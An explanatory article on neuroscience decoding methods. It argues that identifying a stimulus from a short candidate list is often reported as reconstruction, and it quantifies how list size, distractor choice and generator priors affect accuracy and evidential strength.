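# How small candidate sets make identification look like reconstruction

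## What is the difference between classifying, identifying and reconstructing?

Brain decoding researchers use recordings of brain activity to try to work out what a person was seeing, hearing or thinking about. AI researchers do something similar when they examine a neural network's internal numbers to find out what the network represents. In both fields, results range from a correct guess between two options to a whole picture or sentence produced from the data, and people use the same few verbs ("decode", "read", "reconstruct") for all of them.

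Suppose a person lies in a scanner and looks at one of ten pictures, and a computer program names the right picture from the scan. The program already had the list of ten pictures and earlier scans of the same person looking at each of them, so it only had to find which of ten known patterns the new scan resembled most. It did not have to work out that the picture showed a dog, or that the dog was brown and stood on the left, even if a headline reports that the program "saw" what the person saw. If the ten pictures differed enough in brightness, a program sensitive only to brightness could get every answer right.

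A *decoder* is any procedure that takes recorded activity, from a brain or an artificial network, and outputs a statement about its content. The *candidate set* is the list of possible answers from which the decoder, or the test that scores it, selects. Here it is the ten pictures, and the nine wrong ones are *distractors*. *Chance level* is the score expected from guessing without any information about the target, here 10%. Selecting from a list is so common in this work that *Encoding and Decoding Models* (Pereira, 2018), a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, describes a good decoder as one that accurately picks the correct stimulus.

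### Three tasks

Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, separated three things that a decoder can do.

*Classification* assigns brain activity to one of the categories used in training. This is usually done with a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the activity at many points in the brain and draws a boundary between the categories. Naselaris and colleagues give the example of a 2003 study by Cox and Savoy, in which people looked at pictures of things such as birds, chairs, garden gnomes, horses and teapots, and classifiers learned to tell the categories apart. A classifier like this can only output one of its labels, so if the person looks at a lighthouse, the output will still be "teapot", "horse" or another label on the list. *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* gives this as the reason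 category decoders are unsuitable for picking out arbitrary images.

*Identification* picks the specific target out of a known candidate set. Unlike a classifier, the decoder doesn't learn a fixed list of labels, so the set may contain items that never appeared in training. In a common version, researchers first fit an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a stimulus. The model describes each picture by features, such as edges at various positions and angles, and learns how strongly each point in the brain responds to each feature. Given a new list of pictures, the model predicts the activity each would evoke, and the decoder picks the picture whose predicted activity is closest to the measured activity. Kay and colleagues did this with natural photographs in 2008.

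In *reconstruction*, the decoder produces a replica of the target without being given a list that contains it. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) write in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* that the word implies the decoder can predict arbitrary values anywhere in the space of possible stimuli. That space is usually far too large to sample. Even a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares allows 2^100 images (about 10^30), so a decoder that reconstructs such images, as Miyawaki and colleagues attempted in 2008, has to handle images it wasn't trained on.

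Bayes' theorem shows how closely the tasks are related. Write *r* for the measured activity, *s* for the stimulus and *f(s)* for its features. Naselaris and colleagues then have

p(f(s) | r) ∝ p(r | f(s)) × p(f(s))

The left side is the probability of the features given the activity, which is what a decoder is meant to estimate. The first term on the right comes from the encoding model. The second is the *prior*, the probability of those features before looking at any activity. Identification computes the right side for every item on the list and picks the one with the highest value. If all the items are equally likely, the prior makes no difference. Reconstruction searches through every possible stimulus, and the prior can matter a great deal there because many different images may explain a noisy recording about equally well.

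A candidate set is an extreme prior because it assigns zero probability to every picture not on the list. An experimenter who supplies ten pictures has therefore provided most of the information in the answer before the scan begins.

### What decoders work with

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. *Natural Image Reconstruction From fMRI Using Deep Learning* notes that it needs no surgery and has high spatial resolution. It is slow, however, because blood responds over seconds. A scan yields one number for each of many thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and the decoder works on the pattern across them. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It follows changes within milliseconds but gives only a rough idea of where they arise. Both signals are noisy. The same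 picture shown twice evokes two somewhat different fMRI patterns, partly because of heat in the equipment, breathing and wandering attention. This noise matters less when the list of candidates is short, because the signal only has to be good enough to tell them apart.

Artificial neural networks give cleaner data because a researcher can exactly copy their *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from those activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Many probes are classifiers, so their outputs also come from a fixed list.

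With both probes and brain decoders, it can be hard to say whether the information came from the recorded system or from the decoder's own computation. Naselaris and colleagues use the retina as an example. A powerful enough nonlinear classifier might tell faces from houses using retinal activity alone, but it would be working out the categories itself, since the retina does not explicitly represent either one. According to Kriegeskorte and Douglas's *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (2019), a successful decoding model shows that information is present in a format that the decoder can exploit. That is a weaker claim than saying the brain or network uses the information, which is partly why researchers who probe language models run control tasks with random labels.

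Many recent decoders first translate the activity into *latent features*, a numerical description of an image or text. These features often come from CLIP (contrastive language-image pretraining), a network that OpenAI trained on images paired with captions and released in 2021. CLIP places images and texts in one space, so a photograph of a giraffe lies near the words "a giraffe" and far from a photograph of a tennis match.

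The latent features that a decoder produces can be used for either identification or reconstruction. For identification, a researcher compares them with the features of every picture on a list and picks the nearest. For reconstruction, the researcher passes them to a *generator*, a model that turns latent features into an image or text. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical image pipeline in which a translator, often plain linear regression, maps brain activity to latent features and a generator then produces the image. Text can also be reconstructed from decoded features. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded fMRI recordings of people watching videos into the features of captions, then replaced words in candidate descriptions until their features matched the decoded ones.

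Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. The latent features steer this process. Training on huge collections of pictures also gives these models a strong prior about what pictures look like. This prior is spread through the trained weights, whereas the prior in the equation above is a separate term that a researcher can inspect. Any detail that the generator's prior adds carries no information about the person in the scanner. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, warn that such a model can produce a photorealistic image that depends only weakly on the brain signal.

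### Where the list comes in

A candidate list can restrict either what the decoder can output or how its freely produced output is scored. Published accuracy figures often don't make clear which way the list was used.

A classifier's output is obviously restricted, but the output of a method that appears to reconstruct images can be restricted too. The image reconstruction in *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network* starts from a large stored set of pictures. The method predicts the brain's response to each picture, finds the pictures most likely to have evoked the measured response, and averages them. The average may not resemble any single picture in the set, but it is always a blend of them. *Gaussian mixture models and semantic gating improve reconstructions from human brain activity* mentions a simpler variant, which selects the most probable image from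 such a set. How far either result counts as a reconstruction depends on how large and varied the set is, and on whether it contains the target.

*Generating Natural, Intelligible Speech From Brain Activity* reports a restricted-choice test of audible words synthesised from brain recordings. For each sound, 55 volunteers chose between the correct word and three distractors drawn at random from the words in the study. They were right 66.1% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. The four options were used only in the listening test, not in the synthesis. The sounds tested were the 30 that correlated best with the original speech, so the score describes the better part of the output.

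A system can score much better when listeners choose from a short list than when they write down what they hear without options. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), reports both kinds of score for a voice that Wairagkar and colleagues synthesised in 2025 using electrodes implanted in one participant's brain. When listeners matched what they heard to one of six sentences, they succeeded 94.34% of the time. When they wrote down what they heard without any options, the median word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the true sentence, was 43.75%. The first figure makes the speech seem nearly perfect, but the second better reflects how well the device would work in conversation, where listeners have no list to choose from.

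Image studies often rely on *pairwise identification*. The generator produces a picture without choosing from a list, and a program then checks whether the result is more like the true picture or a distractor, which is another picture from the test. Chance is therefore 50%. Shirakawa and colleagues calculated how well a decoder can score if it gets only the category right. Suppose the test pictures fall equally into two categories. Half the distractors come from the other category, and the program always chooses the true picture over these. The other half share the true picture's category, so the program chooses correctly half the time, which brings the overall score to 75%.

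### When choosing from a list is the right task

Identification and classification are useful tasks in their own right. A paralysed person who wants to answer yes or no needs a decoder that picks correctly between two options, and a free text generator would only add more ways to make errors. When an experiment uses a fixed set of stimuli, classification is the straightforward aim, as *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) argues for its own recordings. A list can also isolate a scientific question. If a decoder can tell which of several vowels a person is silently forming, and the experiment has excluded other cues, then the recorded activity carries information that distinguishes those vowels. A short list doesn't guarantee success, however. Yang and colleagues cite a decoder of inner speech with eight possible answers that reached 79% in one participant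 and 23% in another, where guessing would give 12.5%.

A well-built identification test can be better evidence than a set of impressive reconstructions. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Phantom Evidence* that a spurious reconstruction looks about as realistic as a genuine one, because the generator supplies the realism in both cases. In an identification test with 100 candidates and hard enough distractors, a decoder with no information will pick the true picture only about one time in a hundred.

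Reporting identification as reconstruction is misleading. The headline about the ten pictures implies that the program would have shown whatever the person looked at. The experiment did not test that, and if the person had looked at a picture outside the list, the program would still have named one of the ten. Yang and colleagues make the same point about language: going from retrieval to generated text is "a change of task", and a high score on retrieval does not carry over to generation.

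The confusion appears in scientific writing as well as journalism. *Consciousness and the Invention of Morel*, a scientific article, cites two studies as reconstructions: the photograph study by Kay and colleagues, which identified pictures from a set, and a 2005 study by Kamitani and Tong, which classified the orientation of striped patterns. Specialists also sometimes disagree about which word applies. In 2009, Brouwer and Heeger decoded colours that were absent from their training data. Naselaris and colleagues describe this as reconstruction, while Shirakawa and colleagues call it identification.

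The choice of verb matters more for speech than for colours, where it may make little difference. Yang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues that synthesised sound from EEG and reported 91.2% listener accuracy for "intelligible utterances". The listeners chose among four known two-syllable Mandarin words.

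## How much does a correct choice from a list show?

The listeners who heard the synthesised Mandarin had only four words to choose from. Even a perfect listener would have answered just two yes-or-no questions about each sound, first which half of the list the word was in and then which of the two words in that half it was. Information theory measures information in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A correct choice among N equally likely items conveys log2 N bits, which is the number of times N must be halved to reach 1. A pair gives 1 bit, four words give 2, a hundred pictures give 6.6 and a thousand give about 10.

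Correctly choosing a ten-by-ten black-and-white grid from a list of a thousand supplies about 10 bits of information. That is about a tenth of the 100 bits needed to reconstruct the grid, since there are 2^100 possible grids.

### What errors cost

Real decoders make mistakes, which lower the figure. If the wrong answers fall evenly across the distractors, the average information per choice is

B = log2 N + P log2 P + (1 − P) log2[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

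Here B is the number of bits, N the number of candidates and P the share of choices that are correct. The first term is the maximum value of B. The other two terms are zero or negative and subtract the uncertainty that errors leave. The fraction (1 − P)/(N − 1) is the probability of choosing any particular wrong item.

A decoder that is right 90% of the time on pairs conveys 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 = 0.531 bits per choice. One that is right 80% of the time on lists of ten conveys 3.322 − 0.258 − 1.098 = 1.966 bits, nearly four times as much. The 91.2% score on the four Mandarin words comes to about 1.43 bits per utterance. The 66.1% score on four English words in the earlier listening test comes to 0.54 bits, about the same as 90% on pairs.

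The formula is standard among engineers who build brain-computer interfaces, which let people type or draw by selecting items with brain signals. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* applies it to a device that identifies one of ten targets every four seconds, for a maximum of 0.83 bits per second. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* credits the formula to Wolpaw and colleagues and warns that it can give unexpected results when its assumptions don't hold.

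Speier, Arnold and Pouratian (2013), in *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models*, showed how much the formula's assumptions affect the result. The formula treats all items as equally likely, each choice as independent of the last, and errors as completely random, none of which is true of typing. They reanalysed an earlier study in which people picked characters from a grid of 36, for which the standard formula gave 25.2 bits per minute. The rate fell to 21.1 when they accounted for some letters being more common than others, and to 12.9 when they also accounted for the two preceding letters, which often make the next one easy to guess. It then rose to 18.1 when they included the information in the errors, because a wrong letter in such a grid is usually close to the right one, or in the same row or column.

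The pattern of errors can matter a lot. Stella, Cerasti and Treves (2013) point out in *Unveiling the metric structure of internal representations of space* that the same percentage of correct answers is compatible with a range of information values. The decoder that gets 80% on lists of ten provides 1.97 bits if its errors are evenly spread, which is the lowest value for that accuracy. If it confuses each item with only one particular partner, every answer narrows the target to two items, and the information rises to 2.60 bits.

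### How the score falls as the list grows

A decoder's comparisons between the target and each distractor are related, because they all involve the same target. On a trial where the recording is clean and the target matches it well, the target will probably beat nearly all the distractors. Accuracy against one distractor therefore can't simply be multiplied to predict accuracy with a longer list. For a decoder that picks the target over a single distractor 90% of the time, raising 0.9 to the 99th power would predict 0.003% accuracy with 100 candidates, far below the 1% expected from guessing.

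A model from signal detection theory, which studies how well a signal can stand out from noise, takes the number of candidates into account. The decoder scores each of the N candidates on how well it matches the recording. The distractors' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The target's score follows the same curve shifted up by c. The decoder is right if the target scores higher than all N − 1 distractors.

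If the target's score on some trial is z, it beats one distractor with probability Φ(z), the area under the bell curve to the left of z. It beats all N − 1 independent distractors with probability Φ(z)^(N − 1). Averaging over the target's possible scores gives the accuracy

A(N) = ∫ φ(z − c) Φ(z)^(N − 1) dz

where φ is the height of the bell curve. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, derive this formula for a broad class of decoding problems. With two candidates it reduces to Φ(c/√2), and setting that to 0.9 gives c = 1.81. The accuracy for longer lists then follows by numerical integration.

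| Candidates (N) | Chance level | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by chance | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10% | 61% | 6.1 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 26% | 26 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 88 | 0.45 |

All four rows describe the same decoder on the same recordings. Its score could be accurately reported in an abstract as 90%, 9%, or 88 times chance.

Dividing by chance does not make studies with different list sizes comparable. Zheng and Benjamini cite a 2016 meta-analysis of visual decoding that defined "decoding strength" as accuracy minus chance, divided by chance, and they note that no theory supports this definition. By that measure, the decoder in the table has a strength of 0.8 on pairs and about 87 on lists of a thousand.

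Bits per choice also vary with the length of the list. They rise at first because a correct choice from a longer list can convey more information, then fall because the test records only the top choice. A target ranked second out of a thousand counts as an error.

Zheng and Benjamini propose instead using the mutual information between stimulus and recording, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other and does not depend on the length of the list. In their theory, c = √(2I), where I is the mutual information in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). For c = 1.81, this gives about 2.4 bits, roughly enough to identify one of five equally likely items without error. The formula holds when stimuli and recordings have many dimensions and the information is small relative to the number of dimensions. It also assumes that the decoder is close to the best possible, and a weaker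 one would make the recording look less informative than it is.

The bell curves are also an assumption, and an important one. *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2020) gives a more general rule and credits the method to the 2008 photograph study by Kay and colleagues. For each trial, let C be the probability that the target outscores one randomly chosen distractor. Accuracy with N candidates is then the average of C^(N − 1) over all trials, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

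Two decoders with the same pairwise accuracy can therefore do very differently on a long list, so a pairwise score alone can't be converted into a score for a long list. If C is 0.9 on every trial, the target always ranks near the top but almost never first, which gives the 0.003% above. If C is 1 on 80% of trials and 0.5 on the rest, perhaps because the person dozed off, pairwise accuracy is again 90%, but the decoder gets 80% right with either 100 or 1,000 candidates. The 26% in the table lies between these cases.

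Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, show that a researcher who has tested a long list can calculate the average accuracy for every shorter list from the target's rank on each trial, with no further testing. For example, a target that ranks fifth out of 100 fails the 100-way test but beats 95 of its 99 distractors, so it would win 96% of pairwise comparisons.

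Predicting accuracy on longer lists is riskier. In simulations, Slavutsky and Benjamini extrapolated from 100 candidates to 2,000, with typical errors below five percentage points in almost all scenarios. But the method assumes that the candidates are independent random draws from one population, and that the decoder scores each candidate without reference to the others. Measuring the distance between decoded features and each picture's features satisfies the second condition. Zheng and colleagues list several common classifiers that don't, including multinomial logistic regression and multilayer neural networks. They also concede that the first condition is only approximately true, since people often choose the candidates at least partly by hand.

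### Why the kind of distractor matters

Hand-picking distractors matters because some are much easier to reject than others. A photograph of a giraffe is much easier to tell from one of a tennis match than from another photograph of a giraffe.

Shirakawa and colleagues worked out what this does to pairwise scores. Suppose the test pictures fall into k categories of equal size, and the decoder knows nothing about a picture except its category. A randomly chosen distractor comes from the target's own category with probability 1/k. The decoder then has to guess, and is right half the time. With probability 1 − 1/k, the distractor comes from another category, and the decoder picks the target with some probability q between 0.5 and 1. Adding the two cases gives

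Acc = 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q

If the decoder separates categories perfectly (q = 1), this becomes 1 − 1/(2k), which gives the 75% already described for two categories, 90% for five and 98.75% for forty. Forty is realistic because Shirakawa and colleagues found about that many clusters of meaning in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a widely used collection of brain scans of people looking at photographs. So a varied set of test pictures raises the score of a category-only decoder, even though it seems like a more demanding test.

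The 90% decoder from the previous table could be one that detects only which of five categories a picture belongs to. In a list of 100 pictures drawn from those categories, about 20 would share the target's category. The decoder would have to choose among them at random, so it would be right about 5% of the time, compared with 26% in the bell-curve model. Long lists reveal this limitation, but less reliably when there are many categories. With forty categories and 100 randomly drawn candidates, only two or three other candidates share the target's category on average, and a decoder that detects only the category picks the right picture about 37% of the time.

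The formula assumes a large test set. In a small one, removing the target leaves noticeably fewer pictures in its category, so distractors come from other categories more often and the score goes up. In their review of imagery decoding, Zhang and colleagues give the exact version for n test pictures, which replaces 1/k with

π = (n/k − 1)/(n − 1)

A decoder that always identifies the correct set but can't tell the pictures within it apart would score 85.3% on 18 pictures in three sets of six. The large-sample formula gives 83.3%. On 12 pictures in two sets, the same decoder would score 77.3%, while the formula gives 75%. These figures assume that distractors come from all the sets.

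Solving the formula for q gives q = (Acc − 0.5π)/(1 − π), which is how well the decoder would have to separate categories to reach a published pairwise accuracy, Acc, with no finer information. If q is above 1, category knowledge can't explain the result under these assumptions. Otherwise it could, although the decoder may still have picked up finer detail. A score of 98.75% with forty categories therefore doesn't show whether the decoder can tell items apart within a category. The simplest way to find out is to draw the distractors from the target's own category.

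The score also depends on the method of comparison. Zhang and colleagues describe one set of reconstructions of imagined pictures that scored 66.15% when people made the pairwise choices and 41.72% when a program compared CLIP features. Chance was nominally 50% in both tests. They conclude that nobody can compare two accuracies without knowing the number of alternatives, how the distractors were chosen and which features were used for comparison.

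### Counting surprise over the wrong space

Kamitani and Shirakawa offer an explanation of why people overrate results like these. When people see a detailed picture that resembles the target, they assume that any picture could have appeared and conclude that a match by luck is almost impossible. But the system could never have produced most pictures. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the resulting overestimate *phantom evidence*.

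Their argument starts from the likelihood ratio, the standard measure of how strongly an observation supports a claim. Let T mean that an output carries information about the particular target, beyond its category and whatever the generator would have added anyway. Let C mean that the output passes some test, such as convincing a viewer. The ratio is

Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

Λ is the probability that a genuine output passes the test divided by the probability that a spurious one does. The odds on T after a pass are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. If spurious outputs pass as often as genuine ones, Λ is 1 and passing the test is no evidence for T.

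The denominator of the ratio Λ is the probability that the system produces a passing output without information about the target. Kamitani and Shirakawa call its reciprocal k_eff, the effective number of options. Then Λ = Pr(C | T) × k_eff, and since no probability exceeds 1, log Λ can't exceed log k_eff. An observer who imagines N possible outputs takes the denominator to be 1/N, and so overestimates log Λ by log(N/k_eff). Making the picture sharper raises N, because there are more possible sharp pictures than blurry ones, but it doesn't raise k_eff.

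They illustrate this with made-up values of N = 1,000,000, k_eff = 50 and a 90% chance that a genuine output passes. The observer believes the ratio is 900,000, but it is 45. If the researchers also ran 20 independent analyses and showed only the best, a spurious output would pass about a third of the time, and the ratio would drop to 2.7.

Their example about brain images also uses assumed numbers. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so someone who was 50% confident that a reconstruction was genuine should move to 51% after seeing that it looks realistic. Now suppose the test is to pick the true picture from 100 candidates, and that genuine reconstructions succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time. The ratio is 90, and a success should move the same person from 50% to 99%.

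The comparison makes a good case against treating realism as evidence, but the figure of 90 holds only if spurious reconstructions do no better than chance. Kamitani and Shirakawa say this will happen if the task is "hard enough", but an ordinary random list may not be hard enough. With forty categories, a decoder that knows only the category would succeed about 37% of the time, as calculated above, and the ratio would be roughly 2.4. With five categories, the ratio would be 18. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that a ratio calculated from the nominal chance level is optimistic if the distractors provide cues.

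The assumed 90% success rate is also hard to reach. In the bell-curve model, a decoder needs a pairwise accuracy of about 99.7% to pick the right item out of 100 nine times in ten. The decoder with 90% pairwise accuracy would pick correctly only 26% of the time, even though its information was genuine, so its ratio would be 26 at best. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that genuine outputs fail harder tests more often, and they advise choosing the test that gives the highest ratio overall.

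The value of k_eff depends on how strict the test is as well as on the variety of the outputs, so what a system "can reach" is not fixed. In the brain-image example, the same generator has a k_eff of about 1.1 when the test is realism and 100 when the test is identification. Kamitani and Shirakawa say this too, and add that other ways of counting options would give larger values and that theirs is the most favourable to their thesis.

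N is even harder to pin down, because it is whatever number the audience has in mind. A specialist who measures chance by running shuffled data through the decoder doesn't assume 1/N. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that phantom evidence measures the gap between what a study reports and how people receive it, so one can state it only relative to a chosen baseline. That seems right, but it makes phantom evidence more useful for explaining a misunderstanding than for judging a study.

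Identification can mislead even with well-chosen distractors if the scoring is circular. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe images generated from decoded CLIP features that scored about 75% on pairwise identification when compared using CLIP features, but close to chance when compared using pixels. They disclose that this result comes from their own group's reanalysis.

None of these objections changes the limit on how strong the evidence from a correct answer can be. That limit depends on how rarely the answer would be given without the relevant information. For a single choice between two candidates, the likelihood ratio is at most 2. Ten independent successes could raise it to about 1,000, but successes that share a decoder, a generator and perhaps a shortcut are not independent. In a simple model by Kamitani and Shirakawa, where any two trials have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred trials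 carry as much information as about nine independent ones, and a thousand carry as much as about ten.

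## Can identification from a large enough set amount to reconstruction?

A correct choice from a longer list is stronger evidence, and in principle a long enough list turns identification into reconstruction. *Identifying natural images from human brain activity* (Kay, Naselaris and colleagues, 2008) defined both tasks as working out which image evoked a given pattern of brain activity, with a list supplied only for identification. A list of every possible image would give the decoder no help, so the two tasks would be the same.

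Real lists are much shorter. Two studies from 2008, one using photographs and the other simple grids, make the best case that a real list can be long enough.

### Picking one photograph from a thousand

Kay and colleagues compared their task to the magic trick "pick a card, any card". Two of the researchers served as subjects, and each viewed 1,750 greyscale photographs of animals, buildings, food, people and other things over five scanning sessions. The team used the recordings to fit an encoding model to each voxel in the brain's early visual areas. This *receptive-field model* describes which part of the visual field the voxel responds to, and which edge angles and levels of detail evoke the strongest response. It predicts the voxel's response to a photograph as a weighted sum of the contrast at each position, angle and level of detail.

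Each subject also looked at 120 new photographs, 13 times each. For each photograph, the team averaged the 13 recordings and compared the average response in 500 voxels with the responses that the models predicted for all 120 photographs. The decoder chose the photograph whose predicted response correlated most strongly with the measured one. It was right for 110 of the 120 photographs (92%) in one subject and 86 (72%) in the other. Guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. With recordings from a single viewing, the decoder was right 51% and 32% of the time.

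Because the models can predict a response to any picture, the team could add candidates without more scanning. They expanded the set to as many as 1,000 with photographs that the subjects had not seen in the experiment. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 lowered the better subject's accuracy only from 92% to 82%. The bell-curve model in the previous section, set to give 92% with 100 candidates, predicts a slightly larger drop, to about 78%.

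The receptive-field models were essential to this result. Without them, the team matched each new recording to the most similar of the 1,750 earlier ones, then picked the test photograph that most resembled the one shown during that earlier recording. The better of two ways of measuring resemblance gave accuracies of 5% and 5.8%.

The team also tested whether the decoder needed more than *retinotopy*, the arrangement by which neighbouring points in the visual field activate neighbouring points in early visual cortex. A decoder might succeed just by detecting where the contrast lies in a picture, so they fitted a simpler model that kept the position and size of the area each voxel responds to but ignored edge angles and levels of detail. It identified 55% of the photographs from the list of 120, averaged over the two subjects, compared with 82% for the full model. So a decoder that can't distinguish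 vertical stripes from horizontal ones could still identify more than half the photographs, presumably because few of the 120 had their contrast in the same places.

*Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model* reports results from an even simpler model, with three fitted numbers per voxel. The model picked the right pattern from 1,000 grids of hexagons, most of them filled at random, 89% of the time, but it picked the right photograph from a smaller set of 200 about 29% of the time. The grids had higher contrast and so evoked stronger responses, and the model leaves out features that matter in photographs. Photographs were also harder to identify when their contrast resembled that of others in the set. When Kay and colleagues' decoder was wrong, it also tended to choose photographs that looked like the right one.

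Kay and colleagues wrote that identification had brought them close to a general visual decoder, but that "the final step" would be to reconstruct the image "instead of selecting the image from a known set".

### Extrapolating to billions

Kay and colleagues estimated that the better subject's accuracy would stay above 10% with up to 10^11.3 photographs, or about 200 billion. That is more than 100 times as many images as Google indexed at the time. For the other subject, the estimate was 10^7.3, or about 20 million. With recordings of single viewings, the estimates fell to between 10^3.5 and 10^5.5 photographs, or about 3,000 to 300,000. Larger sets also separated the two models more clearly. Averaged over subjects, the position-only model's accuracy would drop to 10% at about 126,000 photographs, and the full model's at about 3 billion.

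To get these figures, the team took each recording's correlations with the predicted responses to 999 other photographs and smoothed them into a continuous curve. The share of the curve above the right photograph's correlation gave the probability that one random photograph would correlate more strongly. The rule from the previous section, C^(N − 1), then gave the accuracy for a list of any length. The team also tested a list of six million photographs, and the measured accuracy agreed with the estimate.

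Kay and colleagues estimated that accuracy would fall to 10% at 200 billion candidates, more than 30,000 times the six million tested. A sample of 999 photographs is too small to measure a one-in-a-billion chance that a wrong photograph matches a recording better than the right one, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve's far end. The bell-curve model, set to the same 92% accuracy with 100 candidates, falls to 10% at roughly ten million. The test with six million supports the slower decline that Kay and colleagues estimated, but only up to that size. At 10% accuracy, only about 12 of the 120 test photographs would be identified, so the figure of 200 billion mostly describes the photographs that were easiest to identify.

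Slavutsky and Benjamini tried the same extrapolation method on simulated data. Its errors exceeded five percentage points when they used results for 500 candidates to predict accuracy on lists of up to 2,000, only a fourfold increase.

Even a list of 200 billion would not come close to covering the roughly 10^30 possible ten-by-ten grids, let alone all photographs. *How many faces can be recognized?* (2016) describes the set of possible answers in image recognition as practically infinite.

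### Building an image from small choices

Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, needed no list of candidate images because they broke the image into parts. Their two subjects looked at ten-by-ten grids in which each patch was either a flickering checkerboard or plain grey. The researchers trained 361 small decoders, each covering a single patch or a block of two or four neighbouring patches. Each decoder classified how much of its area was flickering, with two possible answers for a single patch and five for a block of four. The blocks overlapped, and a weighted sum of the decoders' outputs gave the contrast of every patch in the reconstructed image.

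Each of these decoders is a classifier with only two possible answers, but the hundred of them together can produce any of the 2^100 (about 10^30) grids. Splitting up the image also makes training feasible. The subjects saw only 440 random grids, but each patch was flickering in about 220 of them and grey in the rest, so its decoder had plenty of examples of both answers. A classifier that treated each whole grid as a category would have needed recordings for all 10^30 grids.

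This works only if the brain's response to a whole grid is close to the sum of its responses to the individual patches. Miyawaki and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found this for flickering patches, but acknowledge that surrounding patterns can change the response to a patch.

The researchers then tested the decoder on five geometric shapes and five letters, none of which had appeared in training. The reconstructions showed the main features of the originals, with average correlations of 0.68 in one subject and 0.62 in the other. They gave the decoder no list of shapes and no prior about what images look like. A decoder that could only return one of its 440 random training grids would not have produced a plus sign, because random grids almost never contain one.

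Kamitani and colleagues point out that the photograph study also relied on combining parts, because its models predict the response to a new photograph from features they were fitted to. The two studies are more alike than their names suggest. In the photograph study, the list is mainly a way to search, since no computer could predict responses to every possible photograph. The grid study doesn't need the search because each small part can be determined separately.

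### Why ten million random grids are an easy list

Miyawaki and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each reconstruction with a set of candidates, made up of the true grid and random grids, and counting a success when the true grid was the closest. Accuracy was nearly 100% with a hundred candidates and still far above chance with 10 million. They extrapolated that it would stay above 10% with 10^10.8 candidates for one subject and 10^7.4 for the other.

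Random grids differ so much from one another that even an imperfect reconstruction can identify the right one among 10 million. Two random grids differ in about 50 of their 100 patches on average, and rarely in fewer than 35. Suppose a reconstruction gets 80 patches right. The probability that a random grid matches it in 80 or more patches is about 6 in 10 billion, so the true grid will nearly always be the closest of the 10 million. A correct choice from that list supplies only about 23 of the 100 bits needed to specify the grid.

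Near-copies of the true grid are much harder to reject. The table shows what would happen to the same reconstruction, with exactly 80 patches right, on three lists.

| Wrong grids on the list | How often the true grid is closest |
|---|---|
| 10 million random grids | 99.4% |
| One copy of the true grid with a random patch changed | 80% |
| 100 copies, each with a different patch changed | 0% |

Some of the 100 copies have changes that happen to match the reconstruction's mistakes, and those copies are closer to the reconstruction than the true grid is, so only a perfect reconstruction would pass. If errors were independent, a decoder that got each patch right 99% of the time would produce a perfect grid on 37% of trials, and one that got each patch right 95% of the time would do so on 0.6%.

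In the actual experiment, decoders for patches far from the centre of gaze performed close to chance, so a distractor that differed from the true grid only near the edges would have been very hard to reject. Random grids almost never differ from the true grid only near the edges. The reconstructions of letters and shapes are still genuine, but success against ten million random grids is weak evidence that their fine detail is correct.

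### Choosing from a library of photographs

Photographs can't easily be broken down into a hundred two-way choices. *Natural Image Reconstruction From fMRI Using Deep Learning* notes that a linear mapping is usually enough to reconstruct simple patterns, but reconstructing natural images also requires accurate colour, shape and higher-level features.

In 2009, Naselaris, Prenger and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs in *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity*. Their decoder combined a model of how early visual areas respond to a picture's structure, a model of how areas further forward respond to its meaning, and a prior in the form of a large library of natural photographs. The decoder's output was the photograph from the library that best explained the recording. They found that the prior substantially affected the quality of the results.

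Mathematically, this is identification, with the library as the candidate set. But the library may not contain the photograph the person saw, in which case no candidate is correct and researchers have to judge the output by how closely it resembles that photograph.

How close identification can get depends on the library. As a rough illustration, in a library of ten million random grids that does not include the target, the best match would usually differ from the target in about a quarter of the patches, even with a perfect recording. It would take about 6.5 × 10^16 random grids to expect one within ten patches of the target. A set of accurate local decoders is not limited in this way.

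Photographs are more predictable than random grids because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness and the same kinds of scene recur, so a library is more likely to contain a close match. It might well include a dog of about the right size in the right place, but it is much less likely to include the same dog. If that similar dog is selected, the recording may have determined its outline, but the fur and the lawn behind it came from the stored photograph.

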